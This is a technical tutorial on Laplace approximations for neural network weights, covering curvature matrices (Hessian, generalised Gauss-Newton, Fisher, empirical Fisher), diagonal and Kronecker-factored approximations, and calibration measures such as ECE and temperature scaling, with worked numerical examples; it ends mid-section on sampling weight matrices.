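# Laplace approximations for neural networks: fitting them after training and using them for calibrated predictions and abstention

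## The basic idea: a Gaussian around the trained weights

A Laplace approximation estimates the uncertainty in a neural network's weights after ordinary training. It replaces the single setting of the weights found by training with a Gaussian (normal) distribution centered on that setting. The curvature of the training loss at that point determines the Gaussian's width in each direction. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply, because small changes to the weights would spoil the fit, and wide where the loss is nearly flat, because many settings fit about equally well. A prediction then averages the network's outputs over the plausible settings. The usual aim is to produce probabilities that match how often the network is right, so that a user can act on them or have the network decline to answer when they are low.

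### Why a network's confidence can mislead

A classifier's last layer computes one real number, a logit, for each class. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. People commonly read the largest as the network's confidence. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee that this confidence is calibrated, which would mean, for example, that about 80 per cent of the answers with confidence 0.8 are correct.

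Training can work against calibration. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number above one lowers the loss further, so further training keeps raising its confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, traced overconfidence to this effect. They trained a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In the last part of training, its error on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while its cross-entropy on the same images rose. Deeper and wider networks, and networks with less regularisation, tended to be worse calibrated, though the experiments could not establish cause. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty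 quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that newer architectures are often better calibrated straight after training than those in this early work.

A prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the training set left the weights undetermined (epistemic uncertainty). A smudged digit may be a 4 or a 9, and more training images will not settle which. But if two settings of the weights fit the training data equally well and disagree about an unusual image, more data of the right kind would remove the disagreement. The softmax output of one fixed network can represent only the noise, and a Laplace approximation adds an estimate of the uncertainty about the weights. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is partly a modelling choice. For example, the smudged digit stops being ambiguous if the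 model also receives the rest of the postcode.

### From the training loss to a posterior

Write $\theta$ for the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the $N$ training pairs $(x_n, y_n)$. The likelihood, $p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)$, is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the labels in the training set. The prior, $p(\theta)$, is a distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data, which is proportional to likelihood times prior. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

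$$-\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)\; -\; \log p(\theta) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the training set. For the second, suppose the prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and the same prior precision (inverse variance) $\lambda$ for every weight. Then $-\log p(\theta)$ equals $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ plus a constant, which is weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights. Ordinary regularised training therefore already searches for the weights with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$.

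The prior precision $\lambda$ is easy to miscalculate because training code usually averages the loss over examples instead of summing it. A penalty $\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ added to the averaged loss corresponds to $\lambda = Nc$, so with 50,000 images and $c = 0.0001$, the implied prior precision is 5.

### The Taylor expansion

Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ be the summed, regularised loss. The posterior is $\exp(-\mathcal{L}(\theta))$ divided by the integral of that function over all possible weights, and for a real network nobody can compute the integral. The way round it, in the notation of Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, is to expand the loss to second order around the MAP estimate:

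$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{MAP}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}})^{\top} H\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}}).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$ at $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$. The first-order term is missing because the gradient is zero at a minimum. Exponentiating minus this expression gives a constant times a Gaussian bell, and a Gaussian's normalising constant is known, so the difficult integral disappears:

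$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}\!\left(\theta_{\text{MAP}},\, H^{-1}\right), \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla^2_\theta\left[-\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)\right].$$

The Gaussian's mean is the trained weights, its precision matrix is the Hessian, and its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian. Each training example adds curvature to the Hessian, so the variance shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$ in directions that the data constrain. The variance is $1/\lambda$ in directions that the data don't constrain, because only the prior contributes curvature there.

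The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum. In practice people stop training earlier, so the gradient is only near zero and the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, in which case its inverse is not a valid covariance. Software therefore substitutes a curvature matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The Hessian's size is a larger obstacle. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so practical versions keep only its diagonal, a Kronecker-factored form or a low-rank part. The method leaves the trained weights unchanged, so a user can fit the Gaussian to a downloaded, pretrained network, as Daxberger and colleagues point out.

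### One logit, ten trials

The smallest possible case has one weight, a single logit $\theta$. The model's probability of success is the logistic function $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Suppose the data are 8 successes in 10 trials and the prior precision is 1. The regularised loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -8\log\sigma(\theta) - 2\log(1-\sigma(\theta)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2.$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $10\,\sigma(\theta) - 8 + \theta = 0$. The solution is $\theta_{\text{MAP}} \approx 0.90$, a success probability of 0.71. The raw frequency of 0.8 corresponds to a logit of 1.39, so the prior has pulled the estimate towards zero. The second derivative is $10\,\sigma(\theta)(1-\sigma(\theta)) + 1$. At the MAP estimate, the data contribute 2.06 and the prior contributes 1, so the precision is about 3.06 and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{3.06} \approx 0.57$.

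The interval two standard deviations either side of the mean, roughly a 95 per cent interval, runs from about −0.2 to 2.0 in logits, or 0.44 to 0.88 in probability. With 80 successes in 100 trials and the same prior, the MAP logit rises to 1.31 and the precision to 17.8, while the standard deviation falls to 0.24.

Moving one unit up from the MAP logit raises the true loss by 1.37, and moving one unit down raises it by 1.64, while the quadratic expansion gives 1.53 in both directions. The true posterior is skewed slightly towards higher logits, which a symmetric Gaussian cannot represent.

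Laplace began with data of this kind in a 1774 memoir, where he derived an approximate normal posterior for an unknown success probability. Stigler (1986) introduces and translates the memoir in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, and Fischer (2025) reconstructs the argument in *Early Highlights in the History of the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*. Laplace took a uniform prior and expanded around the observed frequency $s/n$, working with the probability directly rather than its logit. For 8 successes in 10, his formula gives a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.126, so the 95 per cent interval extends to 1.05, above the maximum possible probability of 1. Fitting the Gaussian to the logit avoids this problem, so the choice of quantity matters, at least when data are few.

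The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, a rigorous result that grew out of Laplace's calculation, states that under suitable conditions the posterior approaches a Gaussian as observations accumulate, whatever the prior. In Fischer's simplest case, one condition is that the best-fitting parameter converges to a single value. Large networks have many settings that fit equally well, so the theorem does little to justify a Gaussian approximation for them.

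The physicist David MacKay brought the Laplace approximation to neural networks in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), which put error bars on a network's weights and outputs. In a companion paper, *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992), he argued that a classifier should average its output over the posterior. This "moderates" the output, pulling it towards even odds where the weights are uncertain, and MacKay reported that it improved performance.

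### What one Gaussian leaves out

The Gaussian can fail badly even for a network with only two weights. Suppose the output is the product $w_1 w_2$, as in two layers of one unit each, and the data are 100 noisy measurements that average 1, with noise variance 1. Up to a constant, the loss from the data is $50\,(w_1w_2-1)^2$, and a prior precision of 1 adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. The weights that fit the data best lie along a curved valley, the hyperbola $w_1w_2 = 1$. The MAP estimate is very close to this curve, at $w_1 = w_2 \approx 0.995$.

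The curvature across the valley is 198, so the Gaussian is very narrow in that direction. The curvature along the valley is only 2, which gives a standard deviation of 0.71. But the valley curves, while the Gaussian extends in a straight line. Moving two standard deviations along the flat direction leads to the point $(1.995, -0.005)$, where the network's output is about zero instead of one. The quadratic expansion predicts that the loss rises by 2 there, but it actually rises by 52. Weights drawn from the Gaussian can therefore produce networks that fit the training data very badly, even though every derivative at the MAP estimate was correct.

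The same network has a second, equally good minimum at $w_1 = w_2 \approx -0.995$. The Gaussian gives it almost no probability, but this is harmless because flipping the signs of both weights leaves the output unchanged. Real networks also have separate minima, or modes, that correspond to different functions and give different predictions on new inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg consider this the main reason approximations built around one mode understate uncertainty about the weights.

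### Measuring calibration, and the methods to beat

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the cross-entropy loss averaged over held-out examples. The loss on an example is 0.11 when the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. NLL is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. It depends on both accuracy and calibration, so you cannot tell from a change in NLL alone which of them changed.

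A reliability diagram isolates calibration. One sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots the share correct in each bin against the average confidence there. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal and an overconfident one below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. Take 100 invented predictions:

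| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.045 |

The ECE is 7 per cent. Overall confidence (81 per cent) exceeds overall accuracy (76 per cent) by only 5 points because the underconfident bottom bin offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere, whereas ECE counts every gap as positive. ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall, and a useless model can score well on it. A model that ignores its input and answers 50 per cent to every question in a balanced two-class problem has an ECE of zero, though its poor NLL of 0.69 per example reveals the problem.

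The simplest fix for a miscalibrated network is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number $T$, chosen to minimise NLL on held-out data. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give a top probability of 0.87, which falls to 0.67 with $T = 2$. The ranking of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) reports that the best $T$ is typically above 1, because networks are commonly overconfident. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent, and that of a large ImageNet classifier from 6.3 to 2.0 per cent. It did not improve a news-classification model whose ECE was already 0.85 per cent. Any Laplace approximation intended to improve calibration should be compared with this baseline. It may have an advantage on unfamiliar inputs,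 because temperature scaling uses the same $T$ for every input, and a value that suits the held-out data can leave a network confidently wrong when the inputs shift.

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several copies of a network, each trained on the same data from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) uses five copies by default. The copies tend to end up in different modes, so their disagreement captures some of the uncertainty that a single Gaussian misses. Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the de facto gold standard, but note that their advantage shrinks once the individual members are well calibrated. An ensemble of five needs five training runs, while a Laplace approximation needs one run and an estimate of the curvature.

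## Measuring curvature, and keeping only its diagonal

The exact Hessian is too large to store for most networks, and inverting it is even harder because the computation grows with the cube of the number of weights. Exact Hessians are still practical for tiny models, such as the 83-weight network in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026).

Negative eigenvalues arise easily when training stops early. Suppose it stops at $w_1=w_2=0.5$ in the two-weight network from the previous section, whose output is $w_1w_2$. With a prior precision of 1, the Hessian there is

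$$\begin{pmatrix} 26 & -50\\ -50 & 26\end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues 76 and −24. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one direction, and its inverse should be the variance in that direction. A variance of −1/24 is meaningless.

### The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix and the Fisher

The chain rule shows where the negative curvature comes from. Write $f_n$ for the network's $C$ outputs on input $x_n$ (the logits, in a classifier), $J_n$ for the matrix of their first derivatives with respect to the weights, and $\ell_n = -\log p(y_n\mid f_n)$ for the loss on that example. The Hessian of the summed loss, leaving out the prior, is

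$$\sum_n \nabla^2_\theta\,\ell_n \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_n J_n^{\top}\Lambda_n J_n}_{G}\; +\; \sum_n\sum_{c=1}^{C} r_{nc}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_{nc}.$$

Here $r_{nc}$ is the first derivative of the loss with respect to output $c$, and $\Lambda_n$ is the $C\times C$ matrix of second derivatives with respect to the outputs. For squared error with noise variance 1, $r$ is the prediction minus the target and $\Lambda$ is 1. For softmax with cross-entropy, $r_{nc}$ is the predicted probability $\pi_{nc}$, minus 1 if $c$ is the true class, and $\Lambda_n = \mathrm{diag}(\pi_n)-\pi_n\pi_n^{\top}$.

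The first sum, $G$, is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN). It has no negative eigenvalues, because $\Lambda_n$ has none for these losses. The second sum contains the curvature of the network itself, which can have either sign, and the GGN omits it. In the two-weight example, $G$ has 25 in every entry, so adding the prior gives eigenvalues of 51 and 1. The omitted part contributed −75 to each off-diagonal entry.

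Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) proved a bound on the error of this approximation in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. The bound shrinks with the residuals $r_{nc}$ and reaches zero when the model fits the data perfectly. Small residuals can still matter when there are many of them. At the MAP estimate of the two-weight network, the output is 0.99 instead of 1. The GGN plus the prior gives a curvature of 199 across the valley, where the Hessian gives 198, and 1 along the valley, where the Hessian gives 2.

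The Fisher information matrix uses products of gradients instead of second derivatives. For each input, one draws a label $\hat y$ from the model's own predicted distribution, computes the gradient $\hat g_n$ of $-\log p(\hat y\mid x_n,\theta)$, and multiplies it by its own transpose. The Fisher is the expected value over such draws, summed over the inputs:

$$F=\sum_n \mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p(y\mid x_n,\theta)}\left[\hat g_n\hat g_n^{\top}\right].$$

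$F$ equals $G$ whenever $\Lambda_n$ doesn't depend on the label. By the chain rule, $\hat g_n$ is $J_n^{\top}$ times the gradient with respect to the outputs, so $J_n$ comes out of the expectation. This leaves the expected squared gradient with respect to the outputs, which equals the expected second derivative. For example, with two classes and a single logit, the gradient is $\pi-1$ with probability $\pi$ and $\pi$ with probability $1-\pi$, so its expected square is $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is also the second derivative of the loss. Kunstner and colleagues give the general condition that the likelihood belongs to the exponential family and the network's outputs are its natural parameters. Softmax with cross-entropy and squared error with fixed noise both meet this condition. A regression network that predicts its own noise level as well as the mean usually doesn't, because its second derivatives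 depend on the target.

All these matrices measure the curvature of the negative log-likelihood, so the prior always adds $+\lambda I$. The formulas in Daxberger and colleagues have an extra minus sign on the prior's term in the Hessian and are missing a minus sign in the GGN.

### The empirical Fisher

A third matrix has a confusingly similar name. The empirical Fisher replaces the drawn label with the training label:

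$$\tilde F=\sum_n g_n g_n^{\top},\qquad g_n=-\nabla_\theta\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta).$$

This looks like a one-sample estimate of the Fisher, but the training label doesn't come from the model's predicted distribution. The difference is easy to see with two classes and one logit, where a single example contributes the following curvature:

| Probability given to the training label | Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
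|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |

If a model assigns probability 0.99 to each of 100 training labels and is right about 99 of them, the empirical Fisher agrees with the Fisher because the single mistake supplies nearly all of the empirical Fisher. A large network usually fits that last label too, which reduces its empirical Fisher to about a hundredth of the Fisher and makes the Gaussian too wide. One mislabelled image that the network failed to memorise can also outweigh thousands of ordinary images in the empirical Fisher. In regression, the empirical Fisher multiplies each example's contribution by its squared residual, so it is zero when the fit is perfect, while the Fisher is not.

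Defenders of the empirical Fisher reply that it converges to the Fisher at a minimum as data accumulate. Kunstner and colleagues accept this only if the model can represent the true distribution and the data are plentiful relative to its capacity, which they consider unlikely in deep learning. They recommend the true Fisher in virtually all cases. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) still treats the GGN and the empirical Fisher as equivalent, and its formula uses the training labels. In practice, however, Daxberger and colleagues found that the empirical Fisher was better at detecting unfamiliar images, although the GGN tended to do better on test images like the training data.

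Cost is a weak reason to prefer the empirical Fisher, because drawing a label from the model takes almost no time:

| Matrix | Label used | Passes over the data | Backward work per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian | training label | one per weight, if built column by column | one Hessian-vector product in each pass |
| GGN, exact | none | one | $C$ backward passes |
| Fisher, exact | every class, weighted by its probability | one | $C$ backward passes |
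| Fisher, sampled | one drawn from the model | one | one backward pass |
| Empirical Fisher | training label | one | one backward pass |

The number of classes therefore strongly affects how long the exact GGN diagonal takes to compute. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Dangel, Kunstner and Hennig (2019) found in *BackPACK* that the exact diagonal took about a hundred times as long as the sampled version, which took much less time than two backward passes. When they used each diagonal to guide training on the ten-class CIFAR-10, the results differed little.

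With squared error, using the model's most likely label instead of sampling one makes the estimated curvature zero. The most likely value is the prediction itself, so every gradient is zero.

### The diagonal algorithm

The simplest usable Laplace approximation keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher and so treats the weights as independent. The diagonal of $\hat g\hat g^{\top}$ is just the squared gradient, entry by entry, so there is no need to build the full matrix. Starting from the trained network:

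1. Set a running total $s_i$ to zero for every weight $i$.
2. For each training input, compute the predicted probabilities, draw a label from them and backpropagate minus its log-probability.
3. Square each entry of the resulting gradient and add it to $s_i$.
4. After one pass over the data, set the variance of weight $i$ to $1/(s_i+\lambda)$.

The result is one extra number per weight. With a prior precision of 5, a weight whose squared gradients sum to 495 gets a standard deviation of 0.045. A weight that feeds a unit which never activates has a gradient of zero on every example, so it keeps the prior's standard deviation of 0.45. To sample a network, one adds independent Gaussian noise to each trained weight, using that weight's standard deviation.

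Two implementation errors are common. The first is failing to multiply by $N$ before adding $\lambda$ when a program reports the *average* squared gradient, as many do. The second is squaring the combined gradient that deep-learning software normally returns for a whole batch, instead of squaring each example's gradient before summing. The gradients of different examples can cancel. Two examples with gradients of +3 and −3 should add 18 to $s_i$, but the square of their sum is zero. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found this error in two popular software libraries. It is less harmful with labels drawn from the model, because those gradients are independent with mean zero, so the square of their sum has the right expected value.

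van de Ven measured how much such choices matter in elastic weight consolidation, a method for training one network on a sequence of tasks. It penalises changes to each weight in proportion to the Fisher diagonal from earlier tasks, which amounts to using a diagonal Laplace posterior as the prior for the next task. He split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five tasks and ran each variant 30 times:

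| Fisher diagonal | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One sampled label | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Training label | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Training label, squared after summing a batch | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 s |

An exact calculation on 500 examples was faster and more accurate than a rough calculation on all the examples. The batched version scored about as well as the ordinary empirical Fisher, but only because van de Ven tuned the penalty strength separately for each variant. On an easier handwritten-digit benchmark, the best penalty strength was orders of magnitude larger for the batched version than for the exact one. A Laplace approximation has no such penalty strength to compensate for an error in the curvature's scale, so the error gives a posterior of the wrong width.

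### Two correlated weights

Even a perfectly computed diagonal omits the correlations between weights. Consider a model with output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, a prior precision of 1 and nine training examples that all have $x_1=x_2=1$, with noise variance 1. Each example adds 1 to every entry of the precision matrix, so the total is

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}10&9\\9&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. The eigenvalues of $P$ are 19 along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and 1 along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, so the variances in those directions are 0.053 and 1. The diagonal approximation drops the off-diagonal 9s and keeps only the 10s on the diagonal, which gives a variance of 0.1 in every direction.

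| Variance of | Full matrix | Diagonal form |
|---|---|---|
| Weights along their sum (unit direction) | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| Weights along their difference (unit direction) | 1 | 0.1 |
| One weight alone | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| Output for the input (1, 1) | 0.105 | 0.2 |
| Output for the input (1, −1) | 2 | 0.2 |

The diagonal form is too wide where the data constrain the weights and too narrow where they don't, and this makes the spread of sampled predictions wrong in both directions. On the input (1, 1), which matches the training data, the outputs of sampled models have a standard deviation of 0.45 when it should be 0.32. On (1, −1), which is unlike anything in the training data, the standard deviation is also 0.45 when it should be 1.41. Because the samples disagree equally on both inputs, their disagreement can't be used to detect that the second is unfamiliar.

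The excess spread on familiar inputs grows with the number of weights. If 100 weights feed the output instead of two, with every input equal to 1 and the same nine examples, the output's true standard deviation is 0.33, but the diagonal form gives 3.2. It treats the errors in the 100 weights as independent, so they add up when they should mostly cancel. A model sampled from the diagonal form will typically miss the training data by several times the noise. In a classifier, this extra spread pulls the averaged probabilities towards even odds on images that the network had classified confidently and correctly.

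Raising $\lambda$ narrows the Gaussian but cannot restore the missing correlation. In the two-weight case, increasing $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 in the diagonal form lowers the variance for (1, 1) to the correct 0.105, but it also lowers the variance for (1, −1) to 0.105, when it should be 2.

The error from keeping only the diagonal depends on the choice of coordinates. If we described the same model by the sum and difference of its weights, the precision matrix would already be diagonal and nothing would be lost. The precision matrix for ordinary network weights is seldom diagonal. Daxberger and colleagues found diagonal approximations significantly worse than Kronecker-factored ones and advise against using the diagonal ones.

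### Where diagonal forms are still used

Many applications need only a ranking of the weights by importance, so an error in the overall scale doesn't matter. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) examined several of them. Pruning deletes the weights whose removal would raise the training loss least. Fisher merging combines models fine-tuned on different tasks by averaging each weight across the models in proportion to its precision. If a weight is 1 with precision 9 in one model and 0 with precision 1 in another, the merged value is 0.9.

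Li and colleagues also showed that the diagonal can be obtained with almost no extra computation. Adam, a standard training algorithm, already keeps a running average of squared batch gradients. Across six settings, these averages performed about as well as a freshly computed diagonal of the empirical Fisher, which took between 2.5 seconds and 14 hours to calculate. The averages needed rescaling when their absolute scale mattered. On a sequence of CIFAR-100 tasks, they gave 61.5 per cent accuracy without rescaling and 75.3 per cent with it, close to the 76.0 per cent from the freshly computed diagonal.

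A diagonal also suits models that are very large or need a lot of computation, because it takes little memory and gives a variance from a single gradient. In *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025) applied one to a reduced version of GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather in six-hour steps, to estimate errors in derived quantities such as rainfall in a city or the power from a wind turbine. For each forecast, they took the gradient of the quantity with respect to the weights, squared each entry, multiplied it by that weight's variance and added up the results. On held-out weather from 2018 to 2021, ensembles gave the best estimates on average, and the diagonal came close with much less computation.

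This is good evidence that a diagonal can indicate which forecasts are less reliable, but weaker evidence about the absolute size of its variances. Two of the three scores depended only on how the variances compared across forecasts, and Schmitt and colleagues rescaled the variances on separate validation data before computing the third. Adjusting the scale layer by layer improved the results further.

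Other papers use a diagonal mostly for convenience. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) takes an ordinarily trained network that predicts the forces between atoms and fits a diagonal GGN over all its weights. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) uses a diagonal to cut storage from the square of the number of weights to one value per weight. Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, confine the uncertainty in a fine-tuned language model to a few small matrices. A diagonal uses the fewest resources of their options, but a Kronecker-factored form generally performed slightly better.

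*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) simplifies further and gives every weight the same variance. It argues that in large models the inverse curvature, once damped, is already close to a multiple of the identity matrix. It also argues that estimating separate variances without the original training data, which users of a downloaded model rarely have, may introduce more error than it removes. In the example of two correlated weights, this simplification would add no further error, since the diagonal form already gives both weights the same variance.

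## Kronecker-factored curvature

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps the correlations between weights in the same layer, which the diagonal form drops. It stores two small matrices per layer, one describing which inputs tend to be active together and the other describing which outputs tend to affect the loss together. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced the method to speed up training, and researchers later adopted it for Laplace approximations.

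### One layer and one example

A linear layer computes $s = Wa$, where $a$ holds its $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $s$ holds its $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs before any nonlinearity. Appending a constant 1 to $a$ includes a bias. The weight $W_{ij}$ contributes $W_{ij} a_j$ to $s_i$, so by the chain rule the derivative of the loss with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $g_i a_j$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is therefore the outer product $g a^{\top}$.

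Stacking the columns of this matrix into one long vector gives the Kronecker product $a\otimes g$, which replaces each entry $a_j$ with the block $a_j g$. With $a=(1,2)$ and $g=(3,1)$, for example, $a\otimes g=(3,1,6,2)$. The Fisher needs this vector multiplied by its own transpose, and Kronecker products have a convenient rule for that:

$$(a\otimes g)(a\otimes g)^{\top} = aa^{\top}\otimes gg^{\top}.$$

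One example's contribution to the layer's curvature is therefore exactly a Kronecker product of two small matrices. Averaging over labels drawn from the model preserves this form, because the label affects $g$ but not $a$.

### Many examples

A sum of Kronecker products is usually not itself a Kronecker product. K-FAC approximates it by one anyway, averaging the two parts separately:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_na_n^{\top}\otimes \mathbb{E}[g_ng_n^{\top}] \;\approx\; N\,A\otimes G,\qquad A=\frac1N\sum_n a_na_n^{\top},\quad G=\frac1N\sum_n\mathbb{E}[g_ng_n^{\top}].$$

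K-FAC replaces an average of products with a product of averages. Suppose a layer has one weight and the training set has two examples, whose values of $(a^2, g^2)$ are (1, 1) and (4, 4). The average product is 8.5, but the product of the averages is $2.5\times2.5=6.25$. K-FAC underestimates the curvature here because large inputs coincide with large gradients. If the pairs were (1, 4) and (4, 1), the average product would be 4 and K-FAC would overestimate the curvature.

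The overestimate can easily arise in a classifier, where large inputs often produce confident predictions, which have small gradients. For example, a two-class model with logit $2a$ and training inputs of 0.5 and 2 predicts probabilities of 0.73 and 0.98. The expected squared gradients with respect to the logit are 0.197 and 0.018. The exact curvature is 0.12, while K-FAC gives 0.46. Without the prior, K-FAC would make the Gaussian for this weight about half as wide as it should be.

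K-FAC is exact if the gradient part is the same for every example, as it is in a linear model with squared error. The earlier example of two correlated weights is one such model. In that example, $A$ has 1 in every entry, $G$ is 1 and $N$ is 9, so adding the prior gives the full precision matrix instead of only its diagonal.

For networks with nonlinearities, Martens and Grosse interpret the approximation as assuming that products of activations are statistically independent of products of gradients. They call this a major approximation that probably won't become exact under any realistic assumptions. They derive an expression for the error, which vanishes if activations and gradients are jointly Gaussian. K-FAC reproduced the coarse structure of the exact Fisher matrix for a partly trained digit classifier, but that network had only 20 units in each hidden layer, so the result gives limited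 information about large models.

### Fitting and storing the factors

The procedure needs one pass over the training data:

1. Run an input through the network and record the vector $a$ that enters each layer.
2. Add $aa^{\top}$ to that layer's total for the input factor.
3. Draw a label from the predicted probabilities and backpropagate minus its log-probability to find $g$ at each layer's output.
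4. Add $gg^{\top}$ to the layer's total for the gradient factor.
5. After the last example, divide one of the two totals by $N$.

Dividing both totals by $N$ makes the curvature $N$ times too small, and dividing neither makes it $N$ times too large. With 50,000 examples, dividing neither would make the Gaussian's standard deviation about 220 times too small in directions where the data dominate.

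*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) is a tutorial on such details, written because K-FAC code is hard to get right and hard to test. For example, averaging the loss over a batch of 100 makes every $g$ 100 times too small and $gg^{\top}$ 10,000 times too small. The factors can also be in the wrong order, which should be $A\otimes G$ if the software flattens the weight matrix column by column and $G\otimes A$ if it does so row by row. A useful check is to run the code on a single training example, where K-FAC should match the exact block for each layer.

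The savings in storage are enormous for a wide layer:

| Layer | Diagonal | K-FAC | Full block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4096 inputs, 4096 outputs | 16.8 million | 33.6 million | $2.8\times10^{14}$ |
| 3×3 convolution, 512 channels in and out | 2.4 million | 21.5 million | $5.6\times10^{12}$ |
| 4096 inputs, 10 outputs | 40,960 | 16.8 million | $1.7\times10^{9}$ |

At four bytes per entry, the full block for the first layer would take 1.1 petabytes, compared with 134 megabytes for K-FAC. K-FAC uses memory less efficiently when a layer has many more inputs than outputs. In the last row, it stores about 400 times as many entries as the diagonal, nearly all of them in $A$. The thin matrices used in LoRA fine-tuning of language models have the same imbalance, which is a reason to store the larger factor in low-rank form.

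Inverting the curvature also becomes practical, because $(A\otimes G)^{-1}=A^{-1}\otimes G^{-1}$. For the 4096 by 4096 layer, this means inverting two matrices with 4096 rows instead of one with 16.8 million. The number of operations grows with the cube of the matrix size, so it falls from roughly $5\times10^{21}$ to $10^{11}$. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022), one of several works that use K-FAC on these grounds, describes it as apparently the best known trade-off between performance and complexity.

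### Sampling a weight matrix

Write $\tilde A$ and $\tilde G$ for the two factors once they include the number of examples and the prior, which one can add in more than one way. The layer's posterior covariance is $\tilde A^{-1}\otimes\tilde G^{-1}$. A Gaussian over a matrix with a covariance of this form is a matrix normal distribution, and one can sample from it without ever building the large covariance matrix:

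$$W = W_{\text{MAP}} + \tilde G^{-1/2}\, Z\, \tilde A^{-1/2}.$$

Here $Z$ has the same shape as $W$, and its entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying by $\tilde G^{-1/2}$ on the left correlates weights for different outputs, and multiplying by $\tilde A^{-1/2}$ on the right correlates weights for different inputs. Programs often use triangular (Cholesky) factors instead of symmetric square roots, which gives the same distribution. The inverses are needed because $\tilde A$ and $\tilde G$ are factors of the precision. Using them as covariances would give the widest spread to the weights that the data constrain most.

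For a given input $a$, the layer's outputs have covariance

$$(a^{\top}\tilde A^{-1}a)\;\tilde G^{-1}.$$

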